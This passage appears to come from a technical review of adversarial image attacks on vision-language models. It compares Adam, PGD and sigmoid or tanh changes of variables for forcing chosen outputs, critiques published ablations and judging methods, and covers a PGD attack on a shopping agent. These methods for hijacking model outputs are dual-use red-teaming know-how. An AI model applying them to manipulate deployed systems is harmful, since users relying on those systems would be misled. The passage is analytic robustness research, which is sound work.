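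They also showed that a failing example exists for every fixed choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which includes the defaults. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, removed that condition and showed that one slope just above 2 and two slopes of −1 are enough. By their formulas, though, the default settings fail on this sequence only if the large slope is between 2 and about 2.00005, where all values of $x$ are almost equally good.

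This example also doesn't describe the usual attack, in which the loss is a fixed function of the image. It is more relevant when an attacker switches between prompts to make one image work for all of them, because one prompt might occasionally give a large, important gradient while the others give small ones in the opposite direction.

Toint (2023), in *Divergence of the ADAM algorithm with fixed-stepsize*, gives an example with a fixed loss and no noise. The loss is a wavy line whose waves are exactly as long as Adam's step, $\alpha$. Adam lands at the same place on each wave, where the gradient is always −1, so its steps don't shrink and it keeps moving by $\alpha$ forever. Each wave has a dip about a fifth of a step past that point, which Adam never visits. PGD would behave in the same way, and a shorter step would avoid the problem for both.

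Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing Adam's settings, whereas in practice people adjust the settings to the problem. They prove that for a given class of problems Adam does converge if $\beta_2$ is large enough, $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and the step size gradually decreases. The required $\beta_2$ is lower when each gradient uses more of the data, which favours an attack that computes its whole loss at every step. Without noise, Adam also converges with a suitable constant step size, according to *A Theoretical and Empirical Study on the Convergence of Adam* (2023).

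But these proofs guarantee convergence only to or near a point where the gradient is zero or small. Such a point can be a local optimum where the model still writes the original caption.

### An early comparison on vision-and-language models

In 2017, Xu and colleagues tried Adam, RMSProp and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in their attack on models that answer questions about images. SGD moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. RMSProp, like Adam, scales each step using an average of squared gradients, but in its basic form it doesn't average the gradients themselves. They chose Adam, reporting that it "always yields the best attack success rate", but gave no figures for the other two.

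Their result is weak evidence about PGD on a modern VLM. They didn't test sign steps, and SGD is a poor substitute because its steps shrink with the gradient. They also limited the average change to the image with a penalty in the loss, so individual pixels had no fixed budget. The models picked one answer from a fixed list, typically of 3,000, so the loss didn't include a sum over tokens.

Adam also usually failed on the hardest targets, which were answers that didn't fit the question. Xu and colleagues ran the attack from several random starting points and kept the best result, but it succeeded only 7.8% of the time on one model and 4.6% on the other. Wang and colleagues tested a separate question, whether Adam's averaging helps an attacker force a model to produce a whole sentence, by removing the averaging from their own attack.

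## What changes when a smooth function replaces the projection?

Besides adopting Adam, Wang and colleagues replaced the projection with a *change of variables* to keep pixels within the budget. Their attack gives each pixel a variable $z$, which can be any number, and a smooth function turns $z$ into a brightness value inside the pixel's allowed interval. The optimiser updates $z$ rather than the pixel itself.

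### From a free variable to a pixel

Let $x$ be the pixel's original value. Its limits are $l = \max(x - \varepsilon, 0)$ and $h = \min(x + \varepsilon, 1)$, as in PGD. The sigmoid function

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{e^z}{1 + e^z}$$

rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from minus infinity to infinity. Wang and colleagues set the pixel to its lower limit plus a share $\sigma(z)$ of the interval's width:

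$$x' = l + \sigma(z)\,(h - l).$$

For a pixel at brightness 100 out of 255 and a budget of 4/255, the interval runs from 96 to 104. With $z = 0$, the share is one half and the pixel stays at 100. With $z = 1$ it moves to 101.8, and with $z = 3$ to 103.6. No value of $z$ takes it outside the interval, so no projection is needed.

Many attacks use the hyperbolic tangent instead. This is the same curve with a different scale, because

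$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(z/2)\big).$$

The interval that the function covers matters more. Carlini and Wagner used tanh to keep pixels between black and white, with no limit on the change to each one. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* multiplies tanh by $\varepsilon$ and adds the result to the original pixel, which keeps each change within the budget but can make a white pixel brighter than white. Its problem statement also requires values between 0 and 1, so the code has to clip them somewhere. If it clips before the image reaches the model, some white and black pixels can lose their gradient, as with any clipping inside the loss.

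The version with both limits is older than Wang and colleagues' paper. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) as part of IBM's software library for testing classifiers. They note that Carlini and Wagner's own attack for a per-pixel limit takes more computation and doesn't guarantee the result will stay within $\varepsilon$.

| Source | Pixel value | Within the budget | Between 0 and 1 |
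|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* | $x + \varepsilon \tanh w$ | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Nicolae and colleagues | $l + \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)(h - l)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | $l + \sigma(z)(h - l)$ | Yes | Yes |

(Nicolae and colleagues also include a factor very close to 1, which matters for black and white pixels.)

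An attacker can also avoid a separate projection by putting the limit into the loss. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2022) does this for image classifiers, with a loss that covers both the target class and the distance from the original image. But a term in the loss generally only discourages large changes, so the attacker must still check that the final image is within the budget.

### The slope across the interval

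Differentiating the sigmoid form gives

$$\frac{dx'}{dz} = (h - l)\,\sigma(z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big).$$

At $\varepsilon$ = 4/255, an interval that neither black nor white cuts short is 8/255 wide. At its centre the slope is therefore $8/255 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0078$, or two brightness levels per unit of $z$. It falls as the pixel approaches either limit:

| Share of the width, $\sigma(z)$ | $z$ | Change in the pixel (levels) | Slope $dx'/dz$ |
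|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0078 |
| 75% | 1.10 | +2.00 | 0.0059 |
| 90% | 2.20 | +3.20 | 0.0028 |
| 99% | 4.60 | +3.92 | 0.00031 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | +3.99 | 0.00003 |

At 99% of the width the slope is about 25 times smaller than at the centre.

The sigmoid's slope also changes how far a given learning rate moves a pixel. Wang and colleagues found that results levelled off around a learning rate of 0.1. At the centre of the interval, a full Adam step of this size moves the pixel by about 0.2 levels. The same learning rate applied directly to the pixel would move it by 25.5 levels, more than three times the width of the interval. Comparing attacks with and without the sigmoid therefore means little unless each has its own step size. Otherwise, the sigmoid may appear to help only because it shortens the steps.

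Their lowest learning rate, 0.001, has the opposite problem. At this budget, a hundred full steps move a pixel by only 0.2 levels, and rounding to whole levels would remove that change. This fits their explanation that the attack failed there because it had barely updated the image.

### Good solutions at the limits

If the loss were linear in every pixel, the best image within the budget would have every pixel at one of its limits. The true loss is curved, so some pixels are best set between their limits, but for a small budget many will still be best set at a limit. PGD can set them exactly there, whereas the sigmoid only approaches the limit as $z$ grows without bound.

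The attack loses little strength if the search runs long enough. If every pixel moves 99% of the way across its allowed range in the right direction, each change is 3.92 levels instead of 4, and the attack has 98% of the best possible effect under the straight-line approximation. At 90% of the way across, it has only 80%.

The search never reaches the limit, but the saved image can, because at this budget an ordinary image file rounds any change above 3.5 levels to 4. A pixel passes 3.5 levels at $z = \ln 15 \approx 2.7$. If it starts at the centre and takes full steps of 0.1, it gets there in 28 steps. In the tanh form, a pixel has to move only half as far in that form's own variable. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* uses a learning rate of 0.01 and runs for 500 steps. At that rate, a pixel with a steady gradient would need about 136 steps if each were full size.

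The slow approach to the edge of the interval causes more trouble when the pixel has to reverse direction. Suppose a pixel is at 99% of its interval when changes elsewhere in the image reverse its gradient, so it should now decrease. The table compares PGD with a step of 0.2 levels to a sigmoid search with full steps of 0.1 in $z$. Both move a pixel at the centre of its interval at the same speed.

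| Steps after the gradient reverses | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: change in the pixel (levels) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Sigmoid: change in the pixel (levels) | 3.92 | 3.79 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 1.16 |

After 20 steps, PGD has undone the whole change and the sigmoid search has undone about an eighth of it. The delay is longer if $z$ has moved further from zero, because the pixel's value is almost the same at $z = 5$ and $z = 10$, but the search still has to move $z$ back across that distance.

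Carlini and Wagner describe the change of variables as a smoothed version of clipping inside the loss that "eliminates the problem of getting stuck in extreme regions". It replaces a zero gradient with a positive multiple of the true one, but that multiple can be tiny, and the computer rounds it to zero when the variable is far enough from zero. In single precision $\sigma(z)$ becomes exactly 1 at about $z = 17$, and in half precision at about 8. Software that computes the slope from $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$ then gets zero, just as with clipping. For negative $z$ this happens much further from zero, because computers can represent numbers close to 0 more finely than numbers close to 1. The tanh form saturates symmetrically, at about $w = \pm 9$ in single precision.

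### How much does Adam compensate?

Plain gradient descent on $z$ pays for the small slope twice. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}\,\frac{dx'}{dz},$$

so at 99% of the width it is 25 times smaller than it would be at the centre, for the same effect of the pixel on the loss. The step in $z$ is then 25 times shorter, and each unit of $z$ moves the pixel 25 times less. Together these make the pixel's movement about 640 times smaller.

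Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients, so it can undo at most one of these two factors. If it had fully adjusted to the smaller gradient, it would take full steps in $z$ again, but each step would still move the pixel only 0.008 levels instead of 0.2.

With its default settings, Adam does not fully adjust to the smaller gradients, because its average of squared gradients still includes the large ones from when the pixel was near the centre. Suppose the loss falls at a constant rate as the pixel gets brighter, and the learning rate is 0.1. If every step in $z$ were full size, the pixel would reach 99% of the width in 46 steps. Adam takes about 100, and by then its steps in $z$ are roughly an eighth of full size and the pixel is moving nearly 200 times more slowly than at the start.

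These short steps are harmless while the pixel is moving toward its limit, because it has only 0.08 levels left to go. When the gradient reverses, the first steps back are just as short, so the pixel is slow to move away from the limit. The table above assumes full steps and therefore makes the sigmoid look better than it is.

Very small gradients are another weak point, because Adam's steps shrink once the gradient with respect to $z$ is no larger than the constant in its denominator, usually $10^{-8}$. At the centre of the interval, the gradient is this small when the loss changes at a rate of about $10^{-6}$ per unit of brightness, where one unit is the whole range from black to white. At 99% of the width, a rate of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ is already small enough, so the constant is more likely to affect pixels near their limits.

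The substitution removes one conflict between momentum and the projection. No outside operation moves $z$ after Adam has updated it, so Adam's running average matches the moves $z$ has made. But the pixel is still delayed at the limit, and with the sigmoid this delay can last longer than the few steps of delay that momentum causes under projection.

### The same local optima

The chain rule also shows why a smooth substitution can't remove local optima. Each $z$ controls only its own pixel, and the slope $dx'/dz$ is positive for every finite $z$, so the gradient with respect to the $z$ values is zero exactly when the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero. The substitution therefore neither removes nor adds stationary points inside the box of allowed images.

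A local optimum remains a local optimum when the image is written in terms of $z$. The sigmoid is smooth and has a smooth inverse inside the interval, so nearby images correspond to nearby values of $z$. If every nearby image has a higher loss, so does every nearby setting of the $z$ values.

The one-pixel example from the section on local optima makes this concrete. With the sigmoid, the change in the pixel is $u = 8\sigma(z) - 4$, and the landmarks of that loss move as follows:

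| | Change $u$ (levels) | Free variable $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Local optimum | 1 | 0.51 |
| Hump | −1 | −0.51 |
| Best point | −4 | Minus infinity |

At the start, the gradient is −1.5 with respect to $u$ and −3 with respect to $z$. Both are negative, so descent moves up, towards the local optimum. Small gradient steps in $z$ end at 0.51, the same image where PGD stopped. Escaping would take a large step or momentum, as it did without the sigmoid. The best image is now infinitely far away in $z$, although the search only has to get close to that image.

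With hundreds of thousands of pixels, the substitution can still change which optimum the search finds. For very small steps, gradient descent on $z$ is the same as gradient descent on the pixels with a separate step size for each pixel, proportional to the square of the smooth function's slope there. Pixels near the middle of their range move quickly, and pixels near a limit hardly move. The search may therefore reach a better or worse optimum, but smoothness is no reason to expect a better one.

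The substitution also adds flat regions around the limits. If an early part of the search pushes a pixel most of the way to the wrong limit, the gradient with respect to $z$ is small, even though the true gradient may point strongly back into the interval. PGD would move the pixel back at the full step size.

An attack can still fail to converge when it uses a smooth substitution, such as tanh, with Adam. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* uses this combination to make an image's visual tokens resemble those of a second picture, and reports that the attack did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps. The cause could be the learning rate or the loss, which differs from the sequence loss. The paper's comparison with PGD does not isolate the effect of tanh, because its PGD baseline optimises the output text instead of the visual tokens.

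### Black and white pixels at the start

Wang and colleagues begin from the original image, so they first have to find the $z$ that corresponds to each pixel. Solving the sigmoid form for $z$ gives

$$z = \ln \frac{x' - l}{h - x'} .$$

For most pixels, the original value is the midpoint of the interval, so $z = 0$. For pixels close to black or white, the interval is shorter on one side. At a budget of 4/255, a pixel at level 254 can range from 250 to 255, so it starts 80% of the way up the interval, with $z = \ln 4 \approx 1.4$.

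A pure white pixel can range from 251 to 255 and starts on its upper limit, so the denominator is zero and $z$ is infinite. A pure black pixel starts on its lower limit, where $z$ is minus infinity. Ordinary software computes both the sigmoid of minus infinity and its slope as 0, so Adam gets a zero gradient at every step and the pixel stays black throughout the attack.

PGD, by contrast, can darken a white pixel at the first step. The difference matters for white skies and black borders, and also for strong colours, because each colour value has its own $z$ and a single value can be at 0 or 255. Suppose a fifth of an image's values are exactly 0 or 255, and half of those would help the attack by moving inwards. Under the straight-line approximation, with gradients of equal size, freezing that fifth reduces the attack's possible effect by about 11%. The reduction would be far larger for a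 mostly white scanned document.

The usual fix is to start slightly away from the limit. Nicolae and colleagues rescale the pixel's position so that the limits lie at −1 and 1, multiply it by 0.999999, and then apply the inverse of tanh. A white pixel then gets $w \approx 7.25$ instead of infinity. The slope there is 500,000 times smaller than at the centre, so the pixel can move, but only very slowly. Even with full steps of 0.1, it would take 63 steps to darken by half a level. The fix fails in half precision because 0.999999 rounds to 1.

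Carlini and Wagner stretch the range of the tanh function slightly to avoid dividing by zero. In their test on handwritten digits, most pixels started near their minimum or maximum value, yet the change of variables did about as well as projection. So a poor start doesn't necessarily ruin a long attack, though a VLM attack with a few hundred steps has less time to recover.

A larger margin works better. For example, the attacker can start every pixel at $z = 0$, the midpoint of its interval, where the slope is largest. At a budget of 4/255, this makes pure white pixels two levels darker and pure black ones two levels brighter before the search begins, which is within the budget. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* also starts where its slope is largest, but without altering the image, because its interval extends equally far on both sides of every pixel. However, half of a white pixel's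 interval then lies above white.

### Slips in the published algorithm

Wang and colleagues' algorithm makes no exception for black and white pixels when it computes the starting $z$ from the inverse. Their attack succeeded on most images, so either the code includes a safeguard or the frozen pixels were too few to matter.

The sigmoid in the published method is also almost certainly misprinted. It appears as $\sigma(z) = e^x/(1 + e^x)$, with $x$ where $z$ should be. If $x$ were the original brightness, the share would be a fixed number between 0.50 and 0.73 and the search could not change the image, but the attack does change images.

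The minus sign in the update, mentioned earlier, is a slip too, unless Wang and colleagues minimised the negative logarithm of the probability.

The preprint also uses the letter $\epsilon$ both for the perturbation budget and for the small constant in Adam's denominator. Someone implementing the attack could easily put the budget in the denominator without noticing, because the attack would still run. With a steady gradient of 0.001 with respect to $z$, a constant of $10^{-8}$ leaves Adam's steps at full size, while a constant of 4/255 cuts them to about 6% of that size. For reproducing the attack, the code that Wang and colleagues released is a more reliable source than the printed equations for the sign of the update, the loss and this constant.

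## How often does PGD fail in experiments, and how much do the remedies recover?

Wang and colleagues report that PGD fails on LLaVA but don't give a success rate. Their main text doesn't say how many pairs of prompts and images they tried, how many steps they allowed or which budget they used, and its results tables don't include PGD. The closest measurement they give is for their own attack, which had a 71% success rate on Phi-3 without either remedy.

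### The full attack on four models

The experiment measured how often the full attack forces a chosen output, using every combination of five prompts, ten images and ten targets. That makes 500 combinations for each of four VLMs, or 100 per prompt. The table gives the success rates in percent, with averages calculated from the reported figures.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average |
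|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 97 | 100 | 83 | 95 | 97 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 91 | 90 | 91 | 85 | 90 | 89.4 |
| Phi-3 | 96 | 93 | 78 | 92 | 88 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96 | 93 | 78 | 92 | 90 | 89.8 |

LLaVA was the easiest of the four models for the full attack, so PGD's complete failure there is puzzling. If local optima or the projection made PGD useless for whole sentences, the version without the remedies should also have done badly on Phi-3, where the full attack was slightly less successful. A fault in the LLaVA run, such as an unsuitable step size or a raw probability that rounded to zero, would explain both results.

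Some of the figures look unreliable. Wang and colleagues give the overall average as 90.25%, but the 20 entries average 90.75%. A different experiment in the same paper averages 90.25% over its two larger budgets, so the figure probably came from there. Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL also have identical rates for four of the five prompts, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Removing the remedies one at a time

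Unlike the earlier preprint, the conference version of the paper includes an ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Wang and colleagues ran it only on Phi-3.

| Change of variables | Momentum | Success rate | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 71% | 104 |
| Yes | No | 79% | 71 |
| No | Yes | 88% | 45 |
| Yes | Yes | 96% | 26 |

Momentum raises the attack's success rate by 17 percentage points and the change of variables raises it by 8, whether each is used alone or with the other. Together they reduce failures from 29 per 100 attempts to 4. If these figures are taken at face value, momentum helps about twice as much as the change of variables.

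The first row may effectively be PGD. The paper uses "momentum" for both of Adam's running averages, and removing both turns an Adam step into a sign step. The attack would still need a way to keep pixels within the budget, presumably projection. But removing momentum could also mean dropping only the average of the gradients, or taking plain gradient steps, and the paper doesn't specify which.

The number of attempts is missing too. All 14 success rates in the ablation study are whole percentages, which suggests 100 attempts per setting. With 100 attempts, chance alone would produce momentum's gain of 17 points less than 1% of the time. It would produce a gap as large as that between 71% and 79% about one time in five, so the evidence for the change of variables is much weaker. (Using the same 100 combinations in every row would make the comparison somewhat sharper.)

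The results in the other two ablation tables, which vary the learning rate and the momentum coefficient, are another sign of noise. The attack succeeded 90% of the time both at a learning rate of 0.1 and at the default momentum coefficient of 0.9. If the last row above used the same settings, then the same attack scored 90% twice and 96% once. That 6-point difference is nearly as large as the effect of the change of variables.

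### Step size matters more than either remedy

The ablation of the learning rate produced far larger differences than the ablation of the remedies:

| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 46% | 83% | 88% | 90% | 91% |

Raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.03 increased the success rate by 37 points, while both remedies together increased it by 25. Steps three times too small could therefore make a PGD baseline look much worse than it is, and Wang and colleagues don't report trying more than one step size for PGD.

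The same problem affects the comparison with and without the change of variables, because each version needs its own step size. Wang and colleagues give no separate learning rate for the two rows without the sigmoid. If they also used 0.1 there, each full step at a budget of 4/255 would have carried a pixel from one limit to the other, and 71% is surprisingly good for such a crude search. If they used a smaller rate, the result depends on how well they chose it.

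The momentum coefficient hardly affected the success rate, which was 87% at 0.5, 90% at 0.9, 88% at 0.95 and 87% at 0.99. If each setting had 100 attempts, the best and worst differ by three successes, though Wang and colleagues call the impact significant. At 0.5, the average of the gradients goes back only about two steps, so averaging over very few steps seems to be enough.

By average iteration count, the full attack is four times as fast as the stripped-down version. The real speed-up may be smaller if the average includes failed runs, which continue until the attack reaches its maximum number of iterations. If it does include them and the maximum is 300, the 29 failures in the first row account for 87 of the 104 iterations in its average. Successful runs would then average about 24, 10, 10 and 15 iterations for the four rows, making the full attack slower than either remedy alone. With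 a maximum of 200, the averages would be about 65, 37, 24 and 19, and the original order would hold. If the average covers only successful runs, the full attack is four times as fast.

### What GPT-4o counted as success

Wang and colleagues print the instructions they gave GPT-4o for judging whether an attack forced a chosen output. The template has slots for the image, the prompt and the response but none for the target, even though GPT-4o must decide whether the "target output" manipulated the response. Their code may insert the target somewhere, but from the printed template alone, GPT-4o could only judge whether the response seemed out of place. An attack might therefore count as a success if the model wrote only half the target sentence, or a badly wrong description.

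The main table and the ablation study for chosen outputs don't include a test on unaltered images, which would show how often GPT-4o answers "yes" when there has been no attack. The paper reports such a test for most of its other experiments. In one of those experiments, the attacker tries to make the model caption an image when the user asked it to classify the image. GPT-4o counted 81.37% of Phi-3's responses to unaltered images as successful hijackings, because a classification and a short caption can look much the same.

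Long, unusual targets are harder to confuse with an ordinary description. The two sentences in the paper's illustrations, one about a vision-language model and the other about a conference, have nothing to do with the pictures. The true rate of exact matches may therefore be close to the reported rate, but string matching would have measured it directly with almost no extra work.

### Earlier attacks that worked

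Wang and colleagues call their attack the first to control every token of a VLM's output with an imperceptible change. They write in an appendix that no earlier work could do this precisely, but in the same appendix they describe an earlier attack that makes a VLM output specific strings.

That attack comes from *Image Hijacks* (2023), in which Bailey, Ong and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.03. Each search could take up to 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At one step per second, that would allow 43,200 steps, hundreds of times more than the averages in Wang and colleagues' ablation study. Bailey and colleagues then kept the image version with the highest success rate on a validation set and tested it on separate data. According to *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, the attack made LLaVA write a fixed string 94% of the time at a budget of 4/255.

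Simple gradient steps without Adam's averages were enough to make a LLaVA model output a chosen string. Bailey and colleagues also chose their settings more carefully. For at least one of their other attacks, they tried three learning rates from 0.03 to 1.0 and used the validation set to choose between the resulting images. The long search may have made up for the small steps that SGD takes when the gradient is small.

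Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023). They kept to perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 so that an honest user would be unlikely to notice the change. Their attack also maximises the probability of the target tokens with teacher forcing, and they report that it works for both captions and answers to questions about an image.

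In every attempt, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made LLaVA begin its response with text that its safety training should prevent (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, 2023). Each search ran for at most 500 steps, starting from random pixels and with no limit on the size of the change, so the result doesn't show what an attacker can do to a photograph within 4/255. The final changes were still small, with an average L2 norm of 0.86. If pixel values are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a 336 × 336 image would alter each value by less than 0.5/255. Measured by the size of the change, LLaVA was about ten times more vulnerable than the other two models they tested.

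These attacks and the successful Auto-PGD runs by Malik and colleagues make it unlikely that LLaVA has some property that defeats gradient search. Malik and colleagues also used the same search method on LLaVA with its image encoder replaced by FARE, a version of CLIP's encoder designed to resist attacks. FARE gave partial protection at small budgets, but at 8/255 the targeted attacks again mostly succeeded.

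### One-word targets on Qwen3-VL

More recent figures seem to show PGD reaching a ceiling. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* compares two attacks on Qwen3-VL, a newer open VLM, using 469 pairs of photographs. For each pair, the attacker tries to alter the first photograph so that the model reports the main object in the second. For example, the model should report a cat when shown an altered picture of a dog.

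The first attack uses PGD on the sequence loss to make the model answer the question "What is the main object in this image?" with a single target label, such as "cat". Each step is half a brightness level, and a search takes at most 500 steps.

The second attack alters the dog picture to make its visual tokens similar to the cat picture's, without using the output text. It runs Adam for 500 steps, with a tanh change of variables, to maximize the average cosine similarity between tokens at the same position in the two pictures. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The idea is that a language model given the cat picture's visual tokens should describe a cat whatever the user asks.

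Both attacks then face the same three questions. The model must name the cat as the main object, confirm that there is a cat, and deny that there is a dog. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges the answers, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. The share of pairs that pass on all three is:

| Budget | PGD on the output text | Adam on the visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
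| 4/255 | About 24% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | About 24% | 64.4% |
| 16/255 | About 24% | 72% |

Most of this shortfall comes from the questions rather than from a failure of PGD. The sequence loss rewards the model for writing "cat" but doesn't penalise it for still recognising the dog. At 4/255, another 44.3% of the altered images got the model to confirm the cat but failed on at least one of the other two questions, so PGD got the model to confirm the target in about 68% of cases. The visual-token attack did better than PGD on every question except naming the main object, where it succeeded 54.2% of the time. That question is nearly the same as the one PGD optimised for.

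PGD may have gained nothing from larger budgets because its runs stopped before the budget limited them. The search starts from the original image and moves each pixel by half a level per step, so no pixel can move by more than four levels in the first eight steps, and the search is identical at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 during those steps. It stops as soon as every token of the label ranks first under teacher forcing, which can happen quickly because a one-word label has few tokens. Any run that stops within eight steps produces the same image at all three budgets. The researchers stopped early because further optimisation made the model's language worse. The visual-token attack, however, always ran for 500 steps, so it could use the larger budgets.

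A larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows, so the best available image is at least as good, but a search may still end up with a slightly worse one. When Wang and colleagues made LLaVA wrongly deny that an object was in the picture, their success rate fell from 100% at a budget of 4/255 to 97.26% at 16/255.

### Changing the loss but not the optimiser

The two attacks on Qwen3-VL differ in their loss, optimiser, way of staying within the budget and stopping rule, so we can't tell from the gap between them what Adam or tanh contributes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* also includes a comparison that changes only the visual tokens in the loss and keeps the optimiser, the tanh function and the budget of 4/255 the same.

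Qwen3-VL feeds its language model four sets of visual tokens. The main set enters with the text, and three more, taken from different depths of the image encoder, enter at the language model's early layers. A small network called a merger produces each set by combining neighbouring patches.

| Vectors that the attack aligns | Passes all three questions | Names the target |
|---|---|---|
| Main set only | 12.6% | 22.2% |
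| Three further sets only | 50.1% | 64.4% |
| All four sets, before the merger | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| All four sets, after the merger | 38.2% | 54.2% |

With both of Wang and colleagues' kinds of remedy, success still ranged from 12.6% to 50.1% depending on the loss. In the worst case, Adam and tanh did about half as well as plain PGD on the output text. The loss in the main experiment was not the best one, because adding the main set to the other three lowered the success rate by 12 points. On this model, the choice of loss had a larger effect than the gains Wang and colleagues report for their remedies on Phi-3.

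The same paper tests PA-Attack, whose momentum has almost no effect, after adapting it to aim at a second photograph. It did not pass all three questions for any of the 469 pairs at any budget. The step size was always 4/255, as in an official version with a budget of 8/255. At budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, that step is at least as wide as a pixel's whole allowed range, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient jumps to a limit at each step. At a budget of 16/255, the model answered that the original object was absent in 30.9% of cases but named the target in fewer than 1%. The poor result may come from the loss, the step size or both.

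### The same image with a different question

An adversarial image can produce exactly the chosen output for one prompt but fail for another. This differs from a search that never reaches the target. A better optimiser won't necessarily solve it, because the loss includes only the prompt the attacker used.

Videos show the difference clearly. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, the researchers altered 128 short clips at a budget of 2/255 and varied how many frames per second the model saw. With PGD on the output text, the results were:

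| Frames per second | Confirms the target | Denies the original object | Passes all three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.3% | 51.6% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 40.6% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 28.9% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 20.3% | 6.3% |

The model confirmed the target about equally often at every rate, so the attack didn't get any worse at adding the new object. It got worse at removing the old one. The researchers suggest that every extra frame gives the model more evidence of the original scene, which the attack would have to override. (The first two rows use exactly the same frames, yet their rates of denial differ by 11 points, so small differences in this table mean little.)

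*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found a similar pattern in LLaVA. The attack used labels of the form "a photo of [object]" and aimed mainly at the central object in the picture. It worked best on questions about that object. With the more damaging of two PGD settings, LLaVA's score on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present, fell from 85.55 to 58.97. Its score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, fell only from 71.59 to 64.75. Many of those questions depend less on recognising the central object.

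Rewording the question is a milder test. Wang and colleagues show three cases in which an altered image made LLaVA give the same false answer to two versions of a question. With one image, LLaVA named Vint Cerf as both the inventor and the father of the World Wide Web. These are hand-picked examples at the largest budget, 16/255, and the two questions in each case have the same answer. They do show that an altered image can still produce the false answer when the question is worded differently from the one used to make the image.

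The attacker can also optimise for several prompts at once. Bailey and colleagues trained each image on a set of text contexts, so their 94% was harder to achieve than 94% on a single prompt would have been. This method takes more computation because each prompt needs its own pass through the model.

### PGD against a shopping agent

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested PGD on VLMs that shop in a small online store built for the experiment. The VLM receives an order from a user, such as "buy a sweater", and decides what to click based on screenshots of the store. The attacker has altered one of the product pictures. The two models were LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with about 7 billion parameters.

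He compared three attacks in 630 trials per model, each with a budget of 16/255 and a step of 1/255. Two were PGD, one starting from the original picture and the other from a random point within the budget. The third pushed the picture's vectors away from their original values in four versions of the CLIP encoder, without using the language model.

The reported success rates are 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they include mistakes that the models make without any attack. Those mistakes occurred in 9.8% of LLaVA's trials and 1.7% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The table also gives the rise in wrong purchases over these baseline rates, in percentage points.

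| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, reported | LLaVA-1.5, rise | Qwen2.5-VL, reported | Qwen2.5-VL, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from the original picture | 52.6% | 42.8 | 6.5% | 4.8 |
| PGD from a random start | 53.8% | 44.0 | 7.7% | 6.0 |
| CLIP encoders | 66.9% | 57.1 | 15.5% | 13.8 |

PGD affects LLaVA, but these figures don't measure control over its output. Paredes La Torre defines success as getting the agent to buy the attacker's product, but his calculation counts any wrong purchase. In one example counted as a success, the user asks for pants, the altered picture shows a sweatshirt, and the agent buys a golf bag. Forcing the model to produce a chosen caption is much harder than causing a mistake, so the success rate for that could be much lower than the 53.8% here.

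This also helps explain why the attack on the CLIP encoders did best. It doesn't aim for a particular answer, and making the product unrecognisable can be enough to cause a wrong purchase. For LLaVA-1.5, the attacker had the model's image encoder, because one of the four encoders is the 336-pixel CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses, although Paredes La Torre presents the attack as one without access to the target's weights.

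The two versions of PGD did about equally well, and Paredes La Torre takes this as a sign that the loss is fairly smooth around the original picture. The similar averages are weak evidence for that, because each trial had only one start and the two versions could have succeeded on different pictures. He also doesn't state the number of steps, which matters because it takes 16 steps of 1/255 for a pixel to reach its limit.

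He concludes from the low rates on Qwen2.5-VL that it is much more robust than LLaVA. That was true in the shopping experiment, but PGD's 7.7% can't be taken as the limit of what an attacker could do to the model. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* attacked the same model by aligning its visual tokens. At 8/255, half the budget used in the shopping experiment, the attack made the model name the new object, confirm it and deny the old one for 66.1% of pairs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because this attack altered the model's whole input, whereas the shopping agent saw the altered picture as one part of a screenshot. Still, the result shows that small changes to an image can thoroughly mislead Qwen2.5-VL.

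## How can one tell a robust model from a failed attack?

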